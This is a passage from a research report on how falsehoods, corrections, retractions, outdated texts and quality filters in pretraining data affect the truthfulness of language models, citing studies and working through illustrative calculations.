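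But 5% may be the wrong target for pretraining, because the recommendation comes from small fine-tuning runs. The existing 0.26 billion tokens may be enough for continued pretraining, since they would make up 5% of a run of 5.3 billion tokens.

The number of documents about each falsehood could matter more than the overall percentage. The planted text about rival companies worked even as a tiny share of the data, but all of it concerned a few comparisons. Fact-checks cover well over 100,000 different claims, most of them only once. Slocum and colleagues typically needed at least 2,000 documents to implant each belief. If a correction needed as many, which nobody has tested, a developer could cover 1,000 widespread falsehoods with 2 billion tokens, or 0.013% of the corpus. That is far less than 5%, but most of the documents would still be synthetic.

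### Synthetic falsehoods

A program can produce false statements by altering true ones. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, did this to build MisBench, a test of how models handle misinformation. They took facts from Wikidata, such as who a person's employer is, and replaced the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type. They made other false claims by adding dates or changing the description of the subject. Llama 3 70B then wrote a text for each claim in six styles, including news reports, blogs and encyclopedia entries.

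The result was 431,113 questions with 24 texts each, or 10.3 million texts of about 550 tokens. For each question, 18 texts are false, and the other six are presumably the correct version in each style. The whole set is about 5.7 billion tokens, more than 20 times the supply of real fact-checks but less than 1% of the 750 billion.

Some statements generated as falsehoods turn out to be true. Wikidata may list two employers for one person, but Peng and colleagues kept only one answer for each subject and relation. If that answer were replaced with the other employer, the statement would be labelled false but be true. Their dated claims refer to the future, so events could make some of them true. Such wrong labels may do harm, as the maths experiments with automatically inserted mistakes suggested.

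Uniform style is another weakness of generated falsehoods. If one model writes all the falsehoods and people write the true documents, a model in training can predict the label from the style alone. Namjoo and colleagues found such cues in the answers to several benchmarks. Peng and colleagues avoid part of the problem by having the same model write the correct texts too. Dataset builders could do the same, but the generated falsehoods would still differ from those people write. Altuncu and colleagues point out that synthetic claims often lack the context and rhetoric of real misinformation and often don't reflect how it changes over time.

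The generator also makes its own mistakes. Llama sometimes refused to write misinformation, so Peng and colleagues removed texts containing phrases such as "I cannot". They then used another program to check whether each text supported its intended claim, and found it more than 95% accurate on 500 examples. This check covers only the main claim, but a 550-token text contains many other statements. If the generator invents a detail in a text meant to be correct, the builder will present a new falsehood as true.

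Replacing one Wikidata entry with another also tends to produce errors that nobody believes. To correct popular misconceptions, a dataset builder would do better to start with falsehoods that fact-checkers have found circulating, and use a language model to write more versions of each claim and its correction.

### Scoring sources automatically

A developer could tag every page with a reliability score instead of judging claims one at a time. In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters to assign scores from 0.1 to 1.0.

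Researchers built a training set from more than 140,000 web texts. Each text started with the score of its source, a weighted average of ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (40%), Ad Fontes Media (35%) and NewsGuard (25%). Most texts scored above 0.8, so the researchers damaged some of them in eight ways to create less reliable examples. They then used three language models to estimate the share of the original information that a reader could still recover, and multiplied each source score by that share.

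| Change to the text | Information kept | Score if the source has 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Swap words for their opposites | 40% | 0.36 |
| Alter or delete numbers | 50% | 0.45 |
| Reduce words to their stems | 62% | 0.56 |
| Repeat some words | 95% | 0.86 |

The scores therefore reflect both truth and writing quality. An accurate article with its word endings removed would score 0.56, well below a fluent false one from a highly rated source. Replacing words with their opposites can also make a false sentence true, for example by changing "is" to "is not".

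Chandra and colleagues tested the model on sources absent from its training data, so that memorising publishers would not help it. On more than 1,100 texts, its scores were off by 0.09 on average, and it never placed a low-scoring text in the high group or a high-scoring text in the low group. This shows that the model can handle unfamiliar publishers. But the researchers produced the test scores in the same way as the training scores, so the model could do well by spotting damaged text without being able to recognise a well-written falsehood.

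Outside datasets provide a better test. When scores of 0.5 or more counted as reliable, the model was right on 82% of claims from Snopes, 78% from PolitiFact, 75% from FEVER and 71% from LIAR. It did slightly better than the other systems compared, but an error rate of 18–29% is too high for labels that a language model will be trained on as facts. The scores may still help people choose which pages to check. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that giving each source one score, such as 0.9 for every BBC article, ignores differences between articles.

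### Who decides the verdict

Every label depends on someone's judgement of what is false. According to the Australian university UTS (2025), Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg justified ending the company's US fact-checking programme by calling fact-checkers "too politically biased". Meta replaced them with notes written by users. If the criticism is right, a model trained on fact-checks would pick up the bias, and its users could not see where it came from.

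Fact-checkers seem to agree with each other fairly well. Altuncu and colleagues cite a comparison of 749 claims checked by both Snopes and PolitiFact. The verdicts differed on 228 claims, but only one was a real conflict once the researchers allowed for the two rating scales. Other comparisons found less agreement. Five Brazilian organisations reached the same verdict on 97 of 142 shared claims, and two American ones on 49 of 77. A dataset builder who used only the labels "true", "false" and "disputed" would avoid many of the disagreements about degree.

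Agreement among fact-checkers does not rule out a shared bias. Altuncu and colleagues used a classifier to estimate the political leaning of each organisation's reports, and found that more leaned left than right. They do not consider this decisive, because the classifier makes errors. Fact-checkers can also introduce bias through their choice of claims to check. If two parties make equally many false claims but fact-checkers examine four times as many from one of them, a model trained on the archive might learn to distrust that party more, even if every verdict is correct.

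Raza and colleagues would use only claims that experts have clearly discredited, and require extra human review for contested ones. They would also publish the sources and let users report mistakes. These safeguards should work for the claim that vaccines cause autism, but they are less helpful for a disputed economic forecast. Raza and colleagues admit that they have not resolved who decides which claims count as contested.

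Combining verdicts also requires judgement. A majority vote treats all fact-checkers as equally reliable. Altuncu and colleagues suggest giving more weight to credible organisations, but their example score rewards long reports and large numbers of authors, neither of which shows that the verdicts are right. They describe the score as a demonstration and leave the choice of weights to later research.

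A more cautious approach is to store each verdict with its date and the name of the organisation that issued it, and to include conflicting verdicts when they exist. ClaimReview records already contain the organisation and date. "PolitiFact rated this claim false in 2024" stays true even if PolitiFact was wrong, when a plain "false" label would be incorrect. But a model may learn who rejected a claim without learning whether to believe it, so for well-established facts the correction should also state the right answer.

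## Outdated, corrected and retracted texts

Some corrections come from the body that published the mistake rather than from a fact-checker, whose verdict people can dispute. The European Union issues corrigenda, notices of errors in the published text of its laws. The RFC Editor, which publishes technical standards for the internet, keeps a list of verified errata. Scientific journals retract papers. A corpus builder can use these records without judging any claim.

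Outdated, corrected and retracted texts differ from plain falsehoods because only a later document shows that something is wrong with them. The 1962 reference page about the Orvane Tower was true when its author wrote it. A misprint in a law was never right, but it was part of the official text. A retracted paper may contain invented data, or it may be accurate but plagiarized. These texts usually come from respected sources, and the mistake usually appears among accurate statements, so their style and context make them look reliable.

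### Corrections missing from training data

For *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched four public datasets for passages that official bodies had corrected. The legal search used corrigenda that change only the French, Italian or English version of a law. Each corrigendum gives the wrong passage and its replacement, so a program can search for both. In the legal dataset EurlexResources, the program could tell the two versions apart in 2,082 cases, of which 1,989 (95.5%) still had the wrong passage.

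This figure is so high because the dataset contains laws as first published. Gracia found no corrigendum among 337,204 of its documents. The result shows the risk of collecting only originals, but it can't be used to estimate how often errors survive in other datasets. Many of the errors were minor, but 46 of 100 drawn at random changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Without scope, the most debatable of these categories, the number is 20.

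On the open web, at least 124 of 1,764 corrected legal passages (7.0%) appeared in their uncorrected form, mostly on websites not run by the EU. A further check reduced the count to about 116. For internet standards, wrong versions of 60 of 2,321 passages appeared on pages collected more than a month after someone had reported the error. When Gracia instead used the date each erratum was last updated, only two remained.

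The scientific dataset peS2o contained about 12,200 retracted papers, roughly a third of those Gracia looked for. In a sample of 145, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the dataset. Journals had retracted all these papers before December 2022, and peS2o dates from 2023, so its builders could have flagged them.

Not all of these papers are false. Retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27% of the matched papers, paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) or manipulated peer review for 22%, plagiarism for 11%, and duplicate publication for 10%. A builder could correctly label every paper "retracted" and give the reason, but labelling them all "false" would mislabel some accurate ones.

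### What models answer about corrected laws

Gracia then tested five models with 7 to 235 billion parameters on 59 questions about serious corrections, without giving them documents to consult. In 167 of 295 answers, the models gave neither the original nor the corrected version, and only one answer admitted ignorance. Of the 127 answers that gave a version, 57 (45%) gave the wrong one. The uncertainty range is wide (31–60%) because several answers concern the same question. The error rate was 53% for corrections of scope and 32% for the rest. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

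A model that chose between the two versions at random would also be wrong about half the time. To test whether the models could tell which version applied, Gracia showed them both passages in both orders. They chose the corrected one in 53.4% of cases, and naming the law made no difference. The four larger models mostly chose whichever passage came second.

The result changed when each passage had a label giving its date and identifying it as the original text or the corrigendum. The four larger models then chose the corrected passage 99–100% of the time, and the smallest 65% of the time. The test was easy, since the prompt also explained that one version came from a corrigendum, but it shows that the larger models can use this information when it is in the prompt.

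The study does not show that the models learned their wrong answers from these datasets. Gracia compared a legal model, trained on a collection that includes EurlexResources, with the general model it was built from. The legal model preferred the wrong passage in 53.0% of pairs and the general model in 54.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study also tested the models only on passages that had been corrected, so they may do just as poorly on the rest of EU law.

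The study has other weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude did all the readings and classifications, wrote the questions and judged the answers, and the main checks were further readings by the same model. Two other AI systems replaced the lawyer who was supposed to review the severity ratings, and a law student checked only the published examples and a few other items. Gracia recorded the plan for each step in advance, but six controls failed. One was a check of the search rule behind the 95.5% figure, which confirmed only 24 of 30 cases. Gracia then changed the rule, and it passed a new check. Gracia also has a commercial interest as co-founder of a company that develops the study's measurement tool.

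Gracia reports these failures and has published the data. The dataset counts are the most reliable, because others can repeat the searches. The severity ratings and answer scores depend more on Claude's judgement.

### Knowledge of retractions

Models are also poor at identifying retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers. These papers had attracted unusual attention online, and journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so there should have been a good chance that the data mentioned the retractions.

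OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of the papers as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. All three identified 14 papers in common, when fewer than one would be expected if their answers were independent. Some information about retractions had therefore reached the models, but the details they gave were usually wrong. For example, Gemma attributed the retraction of a famous superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data. The journal's notice instead cited the origin of the materials, the measurements and the processing of the data.

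The models may have learned about more retractions than these scores suggest. When they answered that a paper had not been retracted, they often explained that its title and abstract did not mention a retraction. They seem to have searched the prompt instead of using what they had learned in training, so a different question might have produced better answers.

In a test on the full text of papers that journals had not retracted, the models called a paper retracted in only 0.11% of usable answers. However, they could not judge which papers deserved retraction. When Thelwall asked whether papers contained clear errors in their methods, the models answered yes for 58% to nearly 100% of them, depending on the model and the journal. A builder therefore needs a register such as the Retraction Watch database, because a model cannot be relied on to find bad papers by reading them.

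### Removing a claim after training

Journals will retract some papers after a model has already been trained on them. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget particular material. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested unlearning on individual claims, including 141 from 91 retracted papers.

The general method is to make the original answers less likely while keeping answers to other questions likely. For question $q$ and answer $a$, training minimises

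$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\bigl[\log p_\theta(a \mid q)\bigr] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{keep}}\bigl[\log p_\theta(a \mid q)\bigr],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of the knowledge to keep. The researchers wrote two sets of questions about the same claims and used only one for unlearning. If the model had really lost a claim, its score on the other set should have fallen as well.

The table shows the share of exact answers after unlearning with the first set of retracted claims. Gradient difference applies the formula directly. Negative preference optimisation treats the answers to be forgotten as the worse option in a comparison, and this version adds a term to preserve other knowledge.

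| Model | Method | First set | Second set | Claims from cited papers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | None | 87.9% | 84.6% | 87.3% | 58.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Gradient difference | 44.6% | 78.5% | 86.3% | 58.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Negative preference | 62.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 55.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 84.6% | 76.2% | 83.7% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Gradient difference | 67.9% | 75.4% | 85.0% | 64.7% |
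| Llama-3-8B | Negative preference | 33.1% | 12.8% | 66.2% | 51.1% |

With gradient difference, both models forgot many of the answers used in training but could still answer most of the other questions about the same claims. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress particular wordings. The exception is the last row, where forgetting spread to the second set of questions, but Llama also lost nearly 14 points on MMLU. Llama's 12.8% seems too low to be explained by ignorance, because the questions are multiple choice and guessing should score higher, so the model may have learned to avoid the right option.

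Successfully removing a retracted paper's claim from a model would also leave the model unable to warn users who have read the paper that the journal withdrew it.

### Training with dates

Outdated text presents a different problem, because the old claim is still the right answer to some questions. The problem is also hard to fix in later training. *Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters and found that a time gap between training and test data lowered performance, even after fine-tuning. According to *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), performance drops more when models are trained on older text and tested on newer text than when the order is reversed.

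One remedy for outdated text is conditional pretraining with the date as the tag. Suppose 60 documents from before 1987 name the Orvane Tower as the country's tallest building, and 40 later ones name the Kessel Building. Without dates, a model that matches these frequencies gives the Orvane Tower a probability of 0.60, whichever year the question is about. If each document is tagged with its date, the model can learn the right answer for each period.

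In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) tested this with T5, a Google model that fills in missing words. They continued its pretraining on news from 2010 to 2018, with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each text, and trained a control model on the same news without the prefix. They then asked both models about facts that change, such as who holds an office or which team an athlete plays for, and scored the answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the correct answer.

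The model with dates scored 29.6 on the years covered by its training, compared with 28.1 for the control. On 2019 and 2020 it scored 22.2, compared with 19.8. Neither model could predict the changes that happened in those two years, so the later gain came from facts that had stayed the same. The control often chose the most prominent name from the whole period. For 2016 it named Michael Bloomberg as mayor of New York City, while the model with dates correctly named Bill de Blasio. Dates did not help the smallest model, which had 110 million parameters, and helped the 11-billion-parameter model most.

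Dates also reduced the training needed to update a model. The researchers trained both models further on a mixture of old news and news from 2019. With equal parts of each, the model with dates needed 10,000 steps to match a model retrained for 300,000 steps, and it kept its older knowledge. The control improved on 2019 but became worse on earlier years.

A publication date is only a rough guide to when a claim was true, because an article can describe events from decades earlier. Dataset builders can also get the date wrong. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still wrote "Digitized by Google".

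Some developers train a separate model for each cutoff date instead of using tags. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) did this with up to 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, mainly so that tests of economic forecasting would not include later information. Separate models keep information from different periods apart, but a general assistant needs to know about all of those periods.

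Most users don't state a year in their questions, so a model also needs some estimate of the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimated the year each model treats as current from the verb tenses it associates with different years. Across 13 models, this estimate differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. A model used long after training may therefore answer as though no time had passed, unless the developer puts the current date in the prompt.

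The evidence so far is weak on whether it also helps to tag documents by how stable their content is. *KoCo* (2026) pretrained models with tags for source, content and stability. The TruthfulQA score was 36.6% with all three tags and 37.9% without the stability tag, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Training in date order

Developers can train a model on documents in the order they appeared instead of adding dates. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, pretrained two 6-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 2.5 trillion tokens of web text. One was trained on web archives from 2018 to 2025 in chronological order, and the other on archives from 2020 to 2024 in random order, the usual practice.

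The two models did about equally well on general language tests. On questions about more than 7,000 changing facts, the ordered model was more up to date and better at matching facts to years. The shuffled model did best on older years, possibly because the corpus had repeated older facts more often. The comparison is imperfect because the two models covered different periods, but the test used only years up to 2024.

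Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, pretrained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people whose jobs and other details changed between 2000 and 2024. Models trained on the records in strict date order could give the latest facts but lost earlier ones, even when every record included its year. Shuffling the same dated records produced models that could answer for any period.

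The reason lies in how much the year helps with prediction. Let $S$ be the person and the kind of fact, $Y$ the year and $V$ the answer. The most that reading the year can reduce the loss is

$$R = \min_{r} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log r(V \mid S)\bigr] - \min_{p} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p(V \mid S, Y)\bigr] = I(V; Y \mid S),$$

which is the mutual information between answer and year. In the example of the two buildings, it is about 0.67 when all 100 documents are mixed together. In date order, nearly all the documents in any short stretch of training give the same answer, so $R$ is close to zero and the model gains little by learning to use the year.

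Training on records in date order does make new facts easier to learn. Models trained this way needed 27–58% fewer steps to replace a fact than models trained on shuffled records. As a compromise, Zhao and Zhu shuffled the older records and kept the recent ones in order. The resulting model answered well about both periods and took 16–44% fewer steps to update than a fully shuffled one. A similar stage of continued pretraining raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-9B on current facts from 42% to 98%.

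An update counted as complete once the new answer became more probable than the old one. This is a low standard, as the failed repairs in the capitals game showed.

Even without dates, a model may retain some record of when it learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on six datasets, one after another. Linear probes on its activations could distinguish names learned early from names learned late with about 90% accuracy. A model could in principle use this information to prefer newer claims over older ones, but only if the corrections came later in training than the errors.

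### Dropping, replacing or flagging a superseded text

In one of Gracia's examples, the French version of Directive 2002/15/EC, an EU law on working time in road transport, originally required records to be kept for at least one year. A corrigendum changed this to two years. The directive is still in force, and Gracia found the uncorrected version both in EurlexResources and on the web.

Dropping the document also removes the rest of the directive, which is correct. The model must then learn the right figure from another source, and will probably guess if the corpus contains none.

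Replacing the document with the consolidated version, which includes the correction, seems the best treatment for a misprint because it keeps the rest of the law and supplies the right figure. The main drawback is that the model may not be able to explain the discrepancy to someone reading the original text.

Dropping or replacing an incorrect text works only if its copies are treated too. Suppose the wrong figure appears in the official text and on three other pages, while two pages give the right one. A model that matches frequencies gives the right figure a probability of 2/6, or 0.33. Dropping the official text raises this to 2/5, or 0.40, and replacing it raises it to 3/6, or 0.50. Dropping or replacing all four wrong pages raises it to 1. Finding the copies therefore matters more than choosing between dropping and replacing, provided the right figure is in the corpus.

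The builder could also keep the original and add a note that a corrigendum changed one year to two. Such a label worked very well in Gracia's prompts, but nobody has tested it in training on this kind of text. It may not work there, because warnings did little against plausible claims in the experiments with disclaimers, and one year is as plausible as two. The note would probably work better alongside the consolidated version, which states the right figure without any warning. A date alone would not be enough, because the prefix "year: 2002" would teach the model that one year was once the rule, when it was only a misprint.

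Other superseded texts are best treated differently. Replacing the Orvane Tower with the Kessel Building on the 1962 page would create a false statement about 1962, so the dataset builder should keep the page and add its date. A retracted paper usually has no corrected version to replace it. Dropping it is simple, but later papers may still repeat its results. Gracia found that 212 of 397 retracted papers were cited in work published at least a year after the retraction. Flagging the paper instead of dropping it keeps a record that the journal withdrew it.

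The information needed for such flags already exists. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, links laws to their corrigenda. The RFC Editor publishes its errata and the scholarly registry Crossref publishes retraction data, both in machine-readable form. A builder still has to match these records to documents. To account for corrections issued after training, a model has to consult the current record when it answers.

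## What automated filters do to truthfulness

Official registers of corrections cover laws, technical standards and journal articles, but very little of the web. Developers rely on quality filters for the rest, and these filters change the mix of true and false text before anyone decides whether to label or correct it.

### How a quality filter works

Cleaning usually starts with simple rules. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes rules that reduced 252.6 billion web documents to 38.7 billion, or about 15% of the original number. These rules removed pages with banned words in the address, pages that were very short, very long or repetitive, pages with too few letters and digits, and pages that did not seem to be in English.

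Many developers then rank the remaining pages with a classifier. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual method:

1. Choose a small reference set of documents considered good, such as Wikipedia articles, and a sample of ordinary web pages.
2. Convert each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its subject and wording.
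3. Train a simple classifier on equal numbers of both kinds to tell reference documents from web pages.
4. Score every web page by the probability that it belongs to the reference set, and keep the top-scoring fraction.

With an ideal classifier, the score of document $x$ is

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_{\text{web}}$ are the probabilities of such a document in the reference set and on the web. Suppose a polished travel site repeats that the Orvane Tower is the country's tallest building, while a misspelled forum post correctly names the Kessel Building. If text like the travel site's is four times as common in the reference set as on the web, its score is 0.8. If text like the forum post is four times as common on the web, its score is 0.2. A filter with a cutoff of 0.5 then keeps the false page and discards the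 true one.

The reference set determines what counts as quality. For DCLM, a large open corpus, it consisted of synthetic chat data and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The classifier therefore favours text that reads like a clear explanation, whether or not it is right.

FineWeb-Edu, another open corpus, was filtered using grades from a language model instead of a reference set. Llama 3 70B graded sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the developers trained a small classifier to reproduce the grades. The grading instructions, included in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026), give points for relevance to school subjects, coherence, clear style and suitability for young pupils, but not for accuracy. A minimum score of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens, according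 to *GneissWeb* (2025).

The small classifier can process only 512 tokens at a time, and the average English fact-check is longer than that. If the software cuts off the rest, the classifier scores a typical fact-check without its ending, where the verdict may be.

Checks on these filters also tend to overlook accuracy. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), researchers read the 25 highest-scoring pages to confirm that they were informative and well structured, and the 25 lowest-scoring pages to confirm that they were badly written or uninformative. They then tested models trained on the filtered text. A page that looked informative but was false would pass the manual check.

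### What the scores reward

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how much the scores depend on style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact and add none. They then scored both versions with three classifiers.

| Classifier | Average score before | Average score after | Pages that passed a threshold of 3 only after rewriting |
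|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined. In one example, the score for a customer's notes on a cup of chocolate tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76.

Some of the problem comes from the language model that supplied the grades. Three people graded each of 100 pages using the same instructions, and their grades averaged 0.77 points below those of a newer Llama model. The researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

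This experiment shows that the same facts can pass or fail depending on how they are presented. It does not compare true pages with false ones, but a false page rewritten in the same way would probably score higher too, since the classifier has no other source to check it against.

In an analysis first published in 2025, Nait Saada and colleagues examined what these filters select. They pretrained models with 350 million parameters from scratch on filtered web pages, varying the reference set and the strictness of the filter. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on school science questions. But it often made the models worse at predicting the reference documents, and with two of the reference sets the strictest filters gave worse predictions than no filter. The selected pages therefore did not closely resemble the reference set, partly because the scoring formula can give a page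 a high score for being unlike ordinary web text.

The researchers also proposed a test of whether a quality score is meaningful. If one dataset is really cleaner than another, training on it should give better predictions even on the dirtier one, because clean data is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they made dirty data by shuffling the tokens in some documents, but not for the classifier's scores, which they think are closer to measuring style or subject. They conclude that filters are mainly useful for removing bad data. Garbled pages and advertisements are easy to recognise as bad, but well-written false articles are not.

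### Polished falsehoods and rough truths

The evidence that polished falsehoods pass quality filters is therefore indirect. Some of it comes from a study of toxic text, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), which found that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, left in most of the harmful sentences. Truth is harder to score than toxicity, so quality scores are probably an even worse guide to truth.

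Knowing who published a page might help filters find accurate pages, but *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) notes that the usual filters use only the text and ignore the website and the links between pages. Links may not help much. When DCLM's developers grouped pages by PageRank, a measure of how prominently other pages link to them, no group gave better training results than a random sample. They measured general performance, so PageRank could still help find accurate pages.

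Researchers have better evidence that filters discard rough but useful text. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) built a test of rare knowledge from pages that a DCLM-type filter would reject, because those pages contain facts found in only a handful of documents. *AboutMe* (2024) applied ten filters to 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves. The filters removed pages by people in different occupations at different rates, and some removed English pages from countries where English is not the main language. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText also tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. None of these studies measured whether the removed pages were more or less accurate than the pages that were kept.

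Losing rare facts could make a model guess more often. Suppose five pages state a fact and a filter keeps one page in ten regardless of content. The chance that all five pages disappear is $0.9^5$, or 59%, and the chance that exactly one remains is 33%. The singleton argument of Kalai and colleagues implies that a base model will tend to get questions about such facts wrong.

Simple rules can have similar effects. FineWeb, the source of FineWeb-Edu, removes any page on which at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. This rule would remove a forum thread made up of replies such as "No record survives", although that reply may be the only honest answer on the web.

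To reduce these losses, some developers keep a few low-scoring pages at random. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes an early version of this method, which keeps mostly high-scoring pages and some that look unlike the reference set. This preserves variety, but the method is as likely to keep unusual claims that are false as ones that are true.

### Fact-checks that quote the claim

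A page that refutes a claim has to repeat it, so a filter that searches for false or offensive statements may remove the refutation too. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) identifies this problem for counterspeech (speech that answers harmful speech) and reports that teaching systems the difference between using a statement and mentioning it helps. It is plausible that pretraining filters remove fact-checks for the same reason, but this has not yet been shown.

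The crudest filters remove pages for single words, regardless of context. C4's makers dropped every page that contained a word from a list of offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues (2021) found that this disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, but they did not measure its effect on truthfulness. Such a filter would also remove a page that quotes an abusive rumour to refute it, if the rumour contained a listed word.

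Quality classifiers may be less likely to remove fact-checks, since professional fact-checkers write clear, well-organised prose. A filter designed to find falsehoods is more likely to remove them, because the fact-check on the Orvane Tower, for example, repeats the blogger's false claim word for word. Removing that page would also remove the facts about the Kessel Building.

*FLUX* (2026) found that removing individual lines kept more text and produced better models than rejecting whole pages. But removing lines could separate a correction from the claim it corrects. Smaller deletions can also remove signs of doubt. C4's software deletes Wikipedia's "[citation needed]" markers, according to *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), so a doubtful sentence looks as well supported as the sentences around it.

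### Judging models and recent facts

To filter for accuracy directly, a developer could ask a language model whether each page is true. But the model's training data won't cover events after a certain date. If a building taller than the Kessel Building opened in 2026, a model trained on data up to 2025 would have learned that the Kessel Building is the tallest, so it may mark accurate reports of the opening as false.

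In two tests, models fact-checked newer claims less accurately. In *VeriTaS* (2026), models judged claims without searching the web, and their average squared error rose from about 0.6 to above 0.8 for claims made after their training data ended. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 70.07% on older claims to 48.74% on newer ones. These figures combine true claims marked false with false claims marked true, so they do not show how many accurate pages a filter would delete.

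Giving the judge evidence may help. *CAAFC* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that retrieves evidence before Llama 3.3 70B gives a verdict, and reports that the model's training cutoff had little effect. But only eight of the newer claims in the results were true, and the system recognised six of them. Eight is too few to show whether it treats new facts fairly.

A judging model can also disregard the evidence it receives. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that models graded answers reliably against a supplied reference answer when it matched what they had learned in training, but often followed their own knowledge when the two conflicted. *Task Matters* (2025) found the same tendency in GPT-4o and suggests that it may be stronger in more capable models, because GPT-5.2 was the most affected by conflicts in a related test. Models also don't reliably warn that their knowledge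 is old. In *CANDY*'s (2025) tests on Chinese misinformation, they acknowledged their cutoff less than 30% of the time on average.

### Errors passed to the next model

If a model's errors affect which pages remain in a corpus, the next model trained on it may learn those errors more strongly. Suppose 30 documents state a fact correctly and 70 repeat a misconception, so that a model that matches these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.30. If that model filters the same documents, keeping each one with the probability it gives to the document's answer, it keeps an average of 9 correct documents and 49 false ones. A second model trained on the remaining documents then gives the correct answer a probability of 9/58, or about 0.16. If the second model filters the original 100 documents, the probability falls to about 0.07 for a third model trained on the result.

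The same process would help where the correct answer is more common. With 70 correct documents and 30 false ones, the probability of the correct answer would rise from 0.70 to 0.84 and then to 0.93. Repeated filtering of this kind therefore raises the probability of whichever answer is already more common.

So far this is only an argument. The inflated grades behind FineWeb-Edu suggest that a classifier can inherit the faults of the model that graded its training data, but they do not show that errors build up over several generations of models. Developers also add new text and change judges, and either could weaken the effect.

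### How many sound documents a filter removes

Even an accurate filter can remove more true documents than false ones, because false documents are a minority. In a hypothetical corpus of a billion documents, 2%, or 20 million, are false. A filter that catches 90% of the false documents and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would remove 18 million false documents and 49 million true ones.

| | Before filtering | Removed | Left |
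|---|---|---|---|
| False documents | 20 million | 18 million | 2 million |
| Sound documents | 980 million | 49 million | 931 million |

About 73% of the removed documents are sound. Most of them would be false only if the filter flagged fewer than 1.8% of sound documents, which would be hard to achieve given the much higher error rate of the reliability scorer described earlier.

This filter could still make a model more truthful, since the share of false documents falls from 2% to about 0.2%. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, prove a condition for when filtering helps, using a simplified model that matches frequencies. Let $p$ be the probability of the true answer before filtering, and let the filter keep a share $k_T$ of the documents that state it and a share $k_F$ of those that contradict it. The new probability is

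$$p' = \frac{p\,k_T}{p\,k_T + (1-p)\,k_F},$$

which is higher than $p$ only if $k_F < k_T$. In the example, $k_T = 0.95$ and $k_F = 0.10$, so a question with a 70-to-30 split would improve from 0.70 to 0.96.

However, those rates are averages, and the filter may do much worse on some subjects. If its judge misclassified a new fact as false, the rates could be reversed, with $k_T = 0.10$ and $k_F = 0.95$. The probability of the true answer would then fall from 0.70 to 0.20.

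Overall accuracy figures can hide such failures. If the filter removed half of the 264,487 fact-checks in the largest collection, that half would make up only 0.3% of the 49 million sound documents lost. A builder should therefore test a filter separately on fact-checks, recent events and informal text.

### Training without a filter

Earlier experiments had generally supported filtering. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), the study of 28 models mentioned above, Longpre and colleagues found that quality filters improved performance even though they left less training text. Toxicity filters reduced toxic output but harmed performance on other tasks.

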